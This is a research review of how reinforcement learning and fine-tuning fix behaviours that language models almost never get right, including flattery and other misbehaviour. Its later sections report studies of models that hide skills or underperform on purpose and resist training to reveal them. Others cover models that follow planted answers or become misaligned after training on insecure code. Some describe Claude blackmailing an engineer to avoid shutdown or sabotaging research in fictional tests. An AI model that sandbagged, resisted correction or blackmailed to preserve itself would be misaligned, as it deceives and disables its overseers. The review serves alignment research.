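Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only raises the frequency of answers that the base model already gives. According to Yang's summary of a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, trained models did better on the first try, but base models solved more problems when both had hundreds of tries.

Yang's own study gives the best recent evidence for sharpening. It compares 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from, using eight samples per problem. It divides each change in first-try accuracy into three parts:

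- **Finishing:** the model completes its answer before running out of tokens more often.
- **Reliability:** its completed answers are correct more often.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the starting model completed and got wrong all eight times, minus the same measure in reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Much of the apparent new ability also disappeared when Yang checked 121 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. With 56 more samples each, the starting models solved 87 of them. Another 22 no longer separated the models when Yang generated fresh answers, and 9 differed only in how the answer was written, which left three apparent cases of new ability.

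All 20 models were trained from starting models that already reasoned at length and had learned from stronger models' answers, so they may have had less left to discover. Yang's definition also excludes problems on which the starting model sometimes ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit, so the model had to combine steps.

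On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every valid rule, so they could check the model's shortcuts. They found that it had learned to combine steps correctly.

A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning taught the model to remove one component at a time, it rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a type of shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

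This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that a base model almost never produces. But these problems were hard because of the token limit. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within the limit, so it might have solved more of the others with a higher one. Yang would count much of the improvement as finishing within the limit, whereas Abdulsalam and colleagues emphasize that the model found a new way to finish.

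The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its success on grade-school mathematics with both one and 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model. *KARL* (2026) reports that on search tasks, a trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the ability, as Yang's resampling shows.

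None of this shows that a model can learn from a training set on which it never succeeds. Abdulsalam and colleagues drew 60% of the string problems for reinforcement learning from the easiest level, where the base model sometimes succeeded. When they changed pretraining so the model saw fewer simplifying steps in a row, it did not reliably develop shortcuts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build longer solutions it previously lacked. A sycophantic model might therefore learn a kind of honesty it has never shown, but training needs some related success to build on.

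### How to settle a particular case

Drawing more samples is the most direct test, but ruling out very low success rates takes tens of thousands. At that scale, even a judge that is rarely wrong will pass some flattering answers, so someone has to read the apparent successes before they count as evidence.

A test that takes less compute is to write an honest answer and calculate the probability the model assigns to it. This requires no sampling, because the model can score each token of a supplied answer. A low probability doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is absent. If an answer has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, and a flattering answer of the same length could score just as low.

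The model's chance of being honest is the sum of the probabilities of every honest answer. If a model were always honest but chose equally among a trillion wordings, each wording would have a probability of one in a trillion. The probability of a single written honest answer is therefore a lower bound on the probability of honesty, and it may be far below the true value.

Measuring the probability of an opening and sampling the rest of the reply gives a better estimate. Suppose the model begins its reply with "No" with probability 0.0001. The developer supplies "No", draws 50 continuations, and finds that 45 are honest. The overall honesty rate is about 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, plus the probability of honest answers that begin differently. Seeing such rare answers by sampling whole replies would take tens of thousands of samples.

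Qu proposes a similar test with longer openings, called a handoff curve. The developer supplies more and more of a correct answer and records how often the model completes it successfully. If the model becomes much more honest as soon as the reply begins with "No", it probably has a habit of agreeing. If it still gets the physics wrong after being given half of a correct explanation, it probably lacks the knowledge.

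Changing the prompt can also reveal abilities that ordinary samples miss. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The strategy instructions in PSRA work in a similar way. Password-locked models are an extreme case. Researchers train them to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, so such a model might fail thousands of plain prompts but succeed when given the password.

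For the hot-water prompt, the developer could ask the physics question without mentioning a teacher, then ask the model to correct an obviously false claim, and then tell it to check the teacher's claim against the evidence. The first two test separate skills, and passing both doesn't mean the model can combine them. Qu's Qwen models could not learn the combination through reinforcement learning until they were given some examples of it.

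Testing a skill on its own can also miss it. After training on 300 combined examples, models that had never practised the second operation alone still failed almost every time when tested on it alone. But they sometimes used it correctly within a full solution, and reinforcement learning raised their success rates from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

The third test is therefore the most useful, because the developer instructs the model to produce the whole behaviour. If the instruction produces honest answers, the developer can train on them. If neither an instruction nor an honest opening helps, even on easier versions of the prompt, more exploration is unlikely to work and the developer should write demonstrations.

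## Which remedies work on the same unsolved problems?

The studies behind each remedy mostly used different models, problems and budgets, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Qu and colleagues come closest to a common test. In January 2026, they used the same model and the same kind of problem to compare ordinary reinforcement learning, three exploration methods, easier problems, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and their own guidance method, POPE.

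The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The mathematics problems came from three collections and included only those that the model failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The main comparison used 256 of these problems, each with a reference solution that the paper describes as human-written.

### How POPE works

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) puts the opening of a solution in the prompt:

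1. The starting model tries to continue the solution from several evenly spaced points.
2. POPE keeps the shortest opening that leads to at least one success. If none does, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. An instruction tells the model to work out which steps the opening already covers and to continue from there.
4. The model trains with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and plain problems.

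The human-written guidance stays in the prompt during the update, so the model never learns to imitate it. The table shows first-try success on the hard set, the share of hard problems solved within 16 tries, and first-try success on two competitions, all without guidance.

| Training | Hard set, first try | Hard set, 16 tries | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
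| Hard problems | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% | 24.50% |
| SFT on human openings completed by the model | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% | 30.08% |
| Hard + 256 easy problems | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% | 37.19% |
| The same mix with POPE | 14.32% | 38.93% | 58.75% | 38.12% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy problems | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |
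| The same mix with POPE | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 40.45% |

POPE's first-try lead over ordinary training on the hard problems is only two points, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs. The lead is more convincing over 16 tries, at nearly ten points, or about 25 more problems solved. Guidance improves first-try success most when the mix includes 1,000 easy problems.

### Why the exploration methods failed

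Qu and colleagues also trained on hard problems with an entropy bonus, looser clipping and pass@k objectives. None clearly increased the share of problems solved within eight tries compared with ordinary training.

With the entropy bonus, which rewards variety regardless of quality, the model's next-token probabilities became much more even early in training, and the model never recovered.

Looser clipping also raised entropy, which is more surprising because it is meant to help the model learn from rare successes. Qu and colleagues suggest that a successful answer to a hard problem contains tokens the model seldom uses there, such as "Wait" or "maybe". One update takes probability away from the usual tokens without making the whole successful answer likely. Over many updates, the model becomes less certain but no better at the problem. Other settings probably matter too. Most of the study's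 runs set the upper clipping value to 5.0, far looser than DAPO's 0.28, and entropy generally stayed stable in runs that mixed easy and hard problems.

The pass@k objective can't help when every sample fails, and it performed worse as k increased. In a group of n samples, it gives each success a reward of k/n. Each failure gets k/n multiplied by the probability that k − 1 of the other samples, picked at random, include a success. The table shows the difference in reward between a success and a failure in a group of eight.

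| Successes in the group | k = 1 (ordinary training) | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0 |

Qu and colleagues blame the shrinking difference between successes and failures. This explanation fits k = 8, where the difference disappears, and groups that already have several successes. It does not fit a lone success at k = 4, which the objective favours more strongly than ordinary training does. A moderate k may therefore help a model learn from its first success but do little to make it succeed reliably.

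### How easy problems can hold back hard ones

Qu and colleagues tested whether skills from easier problems would help the model find its first successes on the hard ones. They mixed the hard problems with 256 others that the model solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard set was faster at first, then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. When the added problems were ones the model solved about 60% of the time, it learned to solve even fewer hard ones.

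They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update for a problem with success rate p is multiplied by p(1 − p). That is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and about 0.006 at 0.57%, so the easy problem has roughly 37 times the weight of the hard one. Because all the problems share the model's parameters, an update for the easy problem can also make the rare solution to the hard one less likely, which weakens the hard problem's signal further.

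An experiment with two problems shows the effect more directly. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often earned no reward until one lucky success, then learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly, while adding a guided version of the hard problem made it learn faster. The easy problem and the guided version had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty alone does not explain the different results.

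It is unclear whether adding a related easy problem speeds up learning. The paper's text says that it does so slightly, but a figure caption says that it required many more steps than training on the hard problem alone. The experiment also used only one hard problem, and "related" meant that the two problem texts had similar embeddings, so they may not require the same skill.

Some of the harm in the larger mixes may come from less practice on hard problems, which made up only a fifth of the prompts in the mix with 1,000 easy problems. But the guided mix had an even smaller share of plain hard problems and still reached 13.98%. The model trained on the unguided mix solved about a quarter of the hard problems within 16 tries, far more than before training. So easy problems made success much less reliable but did not stop the model from making progress.

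Two other papers find interference between problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning to solve some problems lowers a model's confidence in correct solutions to others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time and found that relearning one could suppress the ability to solve others. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found little conflict between the gradients of correct and incorrect answers, either within a hard problem or across the training batch. This is weak evidence against ray interference because it does not compare the updates for easy problems with those for hard ones.

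### Why guided practice carries over

Guidance starts the model partway through a solution, where it has a reasonable chance of finishing. Once it has learned to finish from there, it only has to reach a similar point by itself. Qu and colleagues argue that reaching that point is easier for models that check their work and backtrack. These models' guided answers often return to earlier steps, so the answers overlap with what the models might write without help.

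To test this, the researchers changed the instruction to tell the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the opening. The model then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the plain ones within 32 tries. This is good evidence that restating the early steps helps learning carry over, and that success with guidance can be a misleading measure of progress. But the new instruction also made the guided task easier, which may have left the model with less to learn.

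The researchers also compared the two trained models' unguided answers to one inequality problem. The model trained with the original instruction used some ideas from the guidance, such as looking for extreme cases, but not the specific sequence from the guidance. The other model's answer had little in common with the guidance. A single problem can only illustrate the explanation, but the first model's answer does not look like simple copying.

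### Failing 128 times did not make a problem unsolvable

Ordinary training on the hard set raised first-try success from 0.57% to 13.55%, which would have been impossible if the model had never solved any of these problems. In the later test, the starting model solved 7.42% of them (about 19 of 256) within 16 tries. Some problems were in the set because the model had been unlucky in the first 128 attempts.

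At a success rate of 0.57%, one pass through the 256 problems with eight samples each would produce about 12 correct answers. The actual number was probably lower because training allowed only 16,000 tokens per answer. Still, a few successes per pass can be enough to start learning. The study therefore mostly compares remedies for rare success, and its results may not apply to a behaviour with a success rate of one in a billion.

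Elsewhere, the paper reports that ordinary training eventually produces reward on only about 6% of the hard problems. But an average first-try success rate of 13.55% is possible only if the model sometimes solves at least 13.55% of them. The two figures must come from different conditions, perhaps different limits on answer length.

Later studies found much smaller gains from ordinary training. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on problems it had failed 64 times, and report that GRPO was unstable and brought little or no improvement. *Off-Context GRPO*, which includes its own version of POPE, comes closest to an independent replication. Ordinary GRPO raised the 7B model's first-try success rate on its failed problems only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while POPE raised it to 6.8%. The share of problems solved within 16 tries was 4.7% before training, 7.0% with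 GRPO and 13.2% with POPE.

Training length may explain part of the difference. *Off-Context GRPO* made four passes through its data. Qu and colleagues list 1,000 training steps with a batch size of 32, which is about 16 passes through 256 problems if the batch size counts answers, or 125 if it counts prompts. Longer training gives ordinary GRPO more chances to find a first success and build on it, so guidance may save time more than it raises the eventual first-try success rate. But the studies also used different models and problems, and *Off-Context GRPO* trained only a small set of added parameters.

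### Did demonstrations get a fair test?

SFT on full solutions raised first-try success on the hard set only to 2.00% and lowered it on AIME from 48.13% to 33.89%. Qu and colleagues say human solutions differ too much from the model's own reasoning. Long training made the model memorize the solutions, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style.

Evidence from other models supports this explanation. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems they had failed 16 times, across mathematics, programming, science and tool use. Another model corrected the failed answers with as few changes as possible. When reference solutions written without regard to the model's attempt replaced these corrections, a score for how well the trained model kept its existing abilities fell from 0.916 to 0.744. How much a demonstration harms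 those abilities therefore depends partly on how far it is from what the model would write.

But the POPE study does not rule out a good warm-up. It first describes its two SFT methods as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but later presents reinforcement learning after SFT as a separate test in an appendix, so it is unclear whether the low scores in the table include a reinforcement learning stage. In the appendix test, reinforcement learning started from the model fine-tuned on human openings with its own completions. The model's answers lost variety, and it solved fewer hard problems than with POPE.

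The amount of data matters too. If SFT used one solution for each of the 256 problems, the listed settings give only six updates. Limozin and colleagues used far more data in their successful warm-ups. We can therefore conclude only that a few hundred human solutions made poor training targets for this model.

Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY, which places outside answers among the model's own samples, but could not get it to train stably on the hard problems with human solutions. They left it out of the comparison, so the study does not show how well injection works when training is stable. *RePO* (2026) also reports that LUFFY is often unstable on hard samples, and attributes this to the need to convert another model's tokens into those of the model being trained. That explanation does not fit human solutions, which can be split directly into the trained model's tokens. Wang and colleagues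 trained LUFFY successfully on a broader set of mathematics problems, where it beat GRPO. The instability may therefore come from combining human text with problems the model almost never solves.

### Why the graph study reached the opposite result

Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding easier graphs to training let a model solve hard graphs it had never solved, whereas Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems reduced gains on hard ones. Much of this conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Training on the hard graphs alone left the model at zero, so adding easier ones could only help. In the mathematics study, an equal mix of easy and hard problems raised performance on the hard ones from 0.57% to 8.22%, but training on the hard problems alone raised it to 13.55%.

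The easier prompts also differed between the graph and mathematics experiments. An easier graph requires the same search as a hard one, with fewer or shorter branches. The easy mathematics problems were ones the model sometimes solved, and they might need entirely different methods from the hard ones. The graph study also had failures when the model could solve the easier graphs with a shortcut instead of the search.

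*Cog-DRIFT* supports this explanation because it makes the same mathematics problem easier. The model first gets the problem with four answer choices, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in, and finally in its original form. It moves to the next version once at least half of its samples are correct, and in every version it must write out the answer instead of choosing a letter. First-try accuracy on the original hard problems rose by 10.11 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and by 8.64 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

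Some of that gain could come from memorizing answers, since the multiple-choice versions show the correct one. The paper also reports improvement on held-out datasets, which is better evidence of learning. The method beat the next-best one by an average of 4.72 points with Qwen and 3.23 with Llama across the paper's six benchmarks, two of which are sets of hard mathematics problems.

The type of task may still matter. One search procedure solves every graph without outside knowledge, while competition problems require many facts and methods.

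For now, a developer has good reason to include easier versions of the failing prompt, but less reason to expect help from unrelated prompts that the model already answers well. The unrelated prompts may still be useful for other purposes. In the POPE study, adding 1,000 easy problems raised AIME accuracy by 12 points over training on hard problems alone. *QuestA* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which easy prompts narrowed the range of problems a model could solve and the model learned slowly from hard ones. It also added partial solutions to the hard prompts.

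### A comparison with equal computation

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) compares more of the remedies under the same computing budget. Its method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, also supplies the opening of a solution, but changes the opening's length as the model improves. Every ten updates, it checks how often the guided samples succeed and lengthens or shortens the openings to keep that rate near one half. Harder problems get somewhat longer openings. Over the last fifth of training, the openings shrink to nothing.

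The table shows first-try accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 new problems from the same difficult collection as the training data.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO, 8 samples per problem | 30.1% |
| GRPO, 16 samples per problem | 31.7% |
| GRPO without the problems the model always fails | 30.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| PrefixRL: fixed openings | 36.2% |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% |

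Leaving out the failed problems made almost no difference, and doubling the samples helped only slightly. Both fixed and adjustable openings did better than a short SFT warm-up. That result agrees with the POPE study on guidance, though the SFT warm-up used only about 8% of the budget.

On its first try and without an opening, the model trained with AdaPrefix-GRPO also solved about 17% of the problems that the starting model had failed 16 times. Beliaev does not report that figure for the other methods, so the study doesn't show how they compare on these problems. The large lead in the table also needs replication, because it comes from a single independent researcher who has not released the training code or detailed logs, and several baselines had only one run. The budget excludes the initial work of measuring how hard the problems are.

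### An experiment that would decide

To settle the disagreement about easier prompts, researchers could repeat both studies with the same three training sets: hard prompts alone, hard prompts plus easier versions of them, and hard prompts plus unrelated prompts of equal difficulty. Every run should sample the same number of answers to the hard prompts, so that reduced practice on them isn't mistaken for interference from the added prompts. The graph problems should be just easy enough for the model to succeed about once in 200 tries, because if it never succeeded, an unhelpful mix couldn't do worse than the hard prompts alone. If the effect depends on how the prompts are related, easier versions should help with both kinds of task and unrelated prompts should slow learning on both.

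Comparing all the remedies would require a better-chosen set of failed problems. Researchers could draw about 1,000 fresh answers to each failed problem and separate the problems with occasional successes from those with none. They could then test each method on both groups: long ordinary training, POPE, easier versions, a warm-up on model-written reasoning, and injection of the same reasoning. Each method should have several runs and the same total computation, including any used to prepare hints or demonstrations. Plotting success on the original problems, without guidance, throughout training would show whether guidance raises the final success rate or only helps the model reach it sooner.

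## Does this hold for removing misbehaviour?

The remedies might rank differently for misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves can usually behave well, while a model that fails a competition problem may not know how to solve it. The jailbreak study by Gupta and colleagues can't settle this, because its models hardly ever failed on every sample. Researchers can get more consistent failure from a model organism, which is a model they train to misbehave so they can test remedies on it.

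In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a model organism much like the model that always agrees with the physics teacher. Their model answers multiple-choice questions normally, but when the prompt points to a wrong option, it usually picks that option.

### A model that follows planted answers

They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,000 questions with written reasoning. 80% of the prompts included a cue that pointed to a wrong option. Some cues looked like grading code, question metadata or a system note. Others appealed to authority, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had said the answer is E. In these examples, the reasoning mentions the cue partway through and ends with the planted answer.

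To remove the habit, they used 1,000 other questions, all with cues. SFT taught correct reasoning and answers. GRPO drew four samples per question and gave +1 for the correct option and −1 for the planted one. They also ran GRPO after a short SFT warm-up, and tested a new method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning):

1. The misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each question, and PEARL stores those that end with the planted option.
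2. PEARL cuts stored answers at two random points in their first 256 tokens.
3. The model being trained writes four continuations from each cut, plus four answers from the start.
4. PEARL compares each continuation only with others from the same cut, and updates the model only on the text it has just written.

POPE starts the model partway through a correct solution. PEARL starts it partway through a bad answer, so that it learns to recover.

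The test used 200 new questions, each asked with and without a cue. Among the questions the model answers correctly without the cue, the exploit rate is the share where adding the cue makes it switch to the planted option.

| Model and training | Exploit rate | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 19.8% | 42.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to cheat | 71.9% | 9.7% | 46.8% |
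| then SFT | 3.9% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| then GRPO | 74.8% | 1.3% | 25.1% |
| then SFT warm-up and GRPO | 1.3% | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| then PEARL | 1.6% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 26.1% | 43.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 45.5% |
| then SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 57.2% |
| then GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 56.1% |
| then SFT warm-up and GRPO | 7.2% | 48.6% | 56.0% |
| then PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 58.7% |

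On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed completely without a warm-up, but with one it had the lowest exploit rate of the methods in the table. The warm-up also lowered accuracy. The model answered 40.8% of plain questions correctly, compared with 47.4% after SFT alone. PEARL also lost accuracy after a warm-up, scoring 42.5%, so the drop isn't specific to GRPO. On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO worked without a warm-up, and adding one didn't improve the results.

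SFT alone did well on both models, which suggests that good demonstrations can fix a habit like this without reinforcement learning. The demonstrations were easy to write here because the researchers already had the answer and correct reasoning for every question.

The accuracy columns matter because a model can stop choosing the planted option and still answer incorrectly. He et al. also tried gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the cheating answers. It cut Qwen3-4B's exploit rate to 0.6%, but accuracy with a cue fell to 0.7%.

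### Was the training signal missing?

He and colleagues suggest that GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B because its samples varied too little, and that the warm-up worked by making some of them correct. The starting accuracy makes this plausible. If every sample had a 9.7% chance of being correct, 66% of groups of four would contain no correct answer. The actual share was probably higher, because some questions are much harder than others. (The 9.7% also comes from answers in which the model always took its most likely next token, while training sampled more freely.)

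However, the same calculation gives 55% for GPT-OSS-20B, which learned well. Each training step used 64 samples, so at these rates Qwen3-4B would have produced about six correct answers per step at the start and GPT-OSS-20B about nine. That difference seems too small to explain why GPT-OSS-20B reached 50.8% accuracy with cues and Qwen3-4B reached 1.3%.

A missing signal also can't explain why Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions without cues fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. A group whose advantages are all zero leaves the model unchanged, and these runs had no drift penalty that could change it. The drop must have come from training on groups whose rewards did vary.

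One possible reason is that GRPO's scoring rule gave −0.2 to an answer that was neither correct nor the planted option, so a group with no correct answer could still produce an update. Suppose three samples choose the planted option and the fourth chooses another wrong option. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.2, which gives the fourth answer an advantage of +1.73. The update would reinforce this random mistake as strongly as a correct answer in its place, which would also get +1.73 because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

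Such groups could be common. If 75% of samples chose the planted option, 10% were correct and 15% were wrong in some other way, 32% of groups would be unanimous. Another 34% would contain no correct answer but still reinforce a wrong one. PEARL leaves these other wrong answers out of its comparisons to avoid this problem, so its success on Qwen3-4B may be due partly to the scoring, not just the new starting points.

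The scoring rule isn't a full explanation either, because GPT-OSS-20B learned under the same rule. And if Qwen3-4B had simply learned to choose other wrong options, its exploit rate should have fallen. By the end of training, though, that rate covered only about 50 of the 200 questions, because the model got the rest wrong even without a cue. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model answered the other 150.

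An earlier draft of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, describes the failure as mode collapse, in which the model's answers become nearly identical. In that case, training would have removed the variation between samples, rather than starting without it. The warm-up's success doesn't decide between these explanations, because making correct answers common would help under any of them. It would be easy to decide between them by logging how many groups were unanimous at each step and repeating the GRPO run with the other wrong answers left out.

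### Carry-over between questions

The GPT-OSS-20B result is good evidence that a model can learn from the prompts that vary and apply what it learned to others. The model trained on 960 questions (60 steps of 16), seeing each at most once, and the test questions were all new. The whole rise in accuracy with cues, from 14.0% to 50.8%, therefore comes from applying what it learned to new questions.

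This looks very different from Yang's physics experiment, in which training on 60 hard problems didn't improve results on 293 others. Each physics problem needs its own facts and methods, whereas ignoring a planted answer is the same act on every question, and the model could already answer 45.5% of the questions when nobody suggested an answer. Habitual flattery is probably closer to this case than to the physics problems. But the test cues came from the same four families as the training cues, so the study doesn't show that the improvement carries over to a new kind of pressure.

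*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports a more complete failure. It trains agents to use tools with limited permissions before riskier ones. With GRPO alone, the reward for Qwen3-4B-Thinking soon fell towards zero and stayed there. When SFT came first, the reward rose steadily to near its maximum. The paper suggests that the original model didn't know how to make tool calls over several turns. If so, SFT supplied a missing skill, and the result is more like the ones from mathematics than like the removal of a bad habit.

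### How long the change lasts

Developers often keep training a model after fixing a fault, and the fault can come back. He and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the repaired models on more cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated mathematical and programming reasoning examples. The table shows exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Repair method | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
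|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL was the most durable method on this model. On Qwen3-4B, it matched SFT at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but SFT was more durable after 2,000.

Showing the model bad openings was not enough to produce PEARL's advantage. Practice at recovering from them on its own also seems to matter. He et al. tried SFT on bad openings followed by a fixed correction sentence and a good answer. After 2,000 cheating examples, that model's exploit rate was 35.4%, the same as for ordinary SFT.

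PEARL also draws up to three times as many samples as GRPO, which could account for some of its lead. With groups of eight instead of four, GRPO's exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples was somewhere above 20%. If it was only slightly above, it was close to PEARL's 21.8%. The paper does compare the methods with equal sampling, but on a different kind of misbehaviour.

Training on the 6,000 reasoning examples even helped the copy of Qwen3-4B on which GRPO had failed. Although the examples had nothing to do with cues, the model's exploit rate dropped from 74.8% to 5.2%, and its accuracy on plain questions recovered to 50.8%. GRPO had therefore disrupted how the model answered without erasing its knowledge.

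It also means that the cheating was easy to remove. If almost any fine-tuning would have removed it, the good results for SFT and PEARL on this model are little evidence that either method would fix a more deeply rooted fault. Training the untouched cheating model on the same 6,000 examples would show how much of the repair needed targeted training.

### Misbehaviour without a cue

He and colleagues built another model organism by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The training made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, it might suggest trying expired medicines when told that a user was bored. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to a standard set of questions as misaligned.

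The repair used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. GRPO and PEARL sampled eight answers at a time and used the judge's score as a graded reward. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after further training on insecure code.

| Repair method | Right after repair | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83% | 14.82% |
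| SFT warm-up, then GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| SFT warm-up, then PEARL | 1.02% | 1.67% |
| GRPO, 8 samples per prompt | 0.25% | 3.22% |
| GRPO, 24 samples per prompt | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| PEARL, 24 samples per prompt | 0.13% | 0.12% |

Reinforcement learning worked better here without a warm-up, probably because uniform failure wasn't a problem. On average, only about six of the misbehaving model's 50 answers to each safety question counted as clearly misaligned, so nearly every group of eight contained good answers to reinforce. A warm-up on another model's answers could add little and may have done some harm. The size of the difference is uncertain because runs varied a lot. The paper also gives two figures for GRPO after a warm-up, 3.15% and 0.75%.

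The last two rows use the same number of samples, so they are the fairest comparison between GRPO and PEARL. Both methods removed nearly all the misbehaviour, and PEARL's repair lasted longer. PEARL's training and testing used the same judge model, which might have made its results look better, but three other judge models also rated very few answers as misaligned after PEARL.

### Restoring a skill that a model hides

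Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made an earlier comparison between demonstrations and reinforcement learning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model when the prompt lacked a password, then tried to restore the hidden skill without the password.

A few good demonstrations were usually enough to restore the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration often restored most of it if the model trained on it many times. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area also restored performance in others, even when each area had its own password.

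The quality of the demonstrations limited how much of its hidden ability the locked model recovered. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but usually well below its own hidden level.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. The main method, expert iteration, sampled one answer to each of 640 problems, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. It restored most of the skill in programming and in finding errors in code. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that was rarely right, and it learned much less. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning restored none of the skill. Starting with SFT on mediocre demonstrations often led to high accuracy in fewer steps.

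These experiments may make both approaches look easier than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so reinforcement learning had useful answers to build on. They also note that a skill may be easier to recover when the model has just been trained to use it. In a small test, models that had learned the password rule from the beginning, rather than through later fine-tuning, took two to four times as much data to unlock.

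Later work also supports using demonstrations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, found that SFT on examples of the same task was the most effective way to recover hidden performance. It recommends reinforcement learning as an alternative when nobody can write good examples but someone can judge the results. It also warns that another model's demonstrations may disrupt a model's own style of reasoning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to withhold a skill can resist reinforcement learning, but that SFT on harmless examples quickly restores the skill.

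### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

The demonstrations in these studies resemble the tests, but a developer also wants good behaviour in situations that nobody thought to include. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would achieve this in Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

Their main tests gave the model control of tools in a fictional company and a chance to pursue its goal unethically, by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of runs on average. They fine-tuned it on several kinds of data.

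| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Its own good answers to similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good answers to similar dilemmas, written under an instruction about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows rejection sampling, which improved the model only modestly even though the model had thousands of successes to learn from. The next row shows self-distillation from an instruction about values. The model always resisted temptation in both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often when given the instruction. A developer who has found a few honest answers should therefore check the reasoning in those answers as well as whether they pass.

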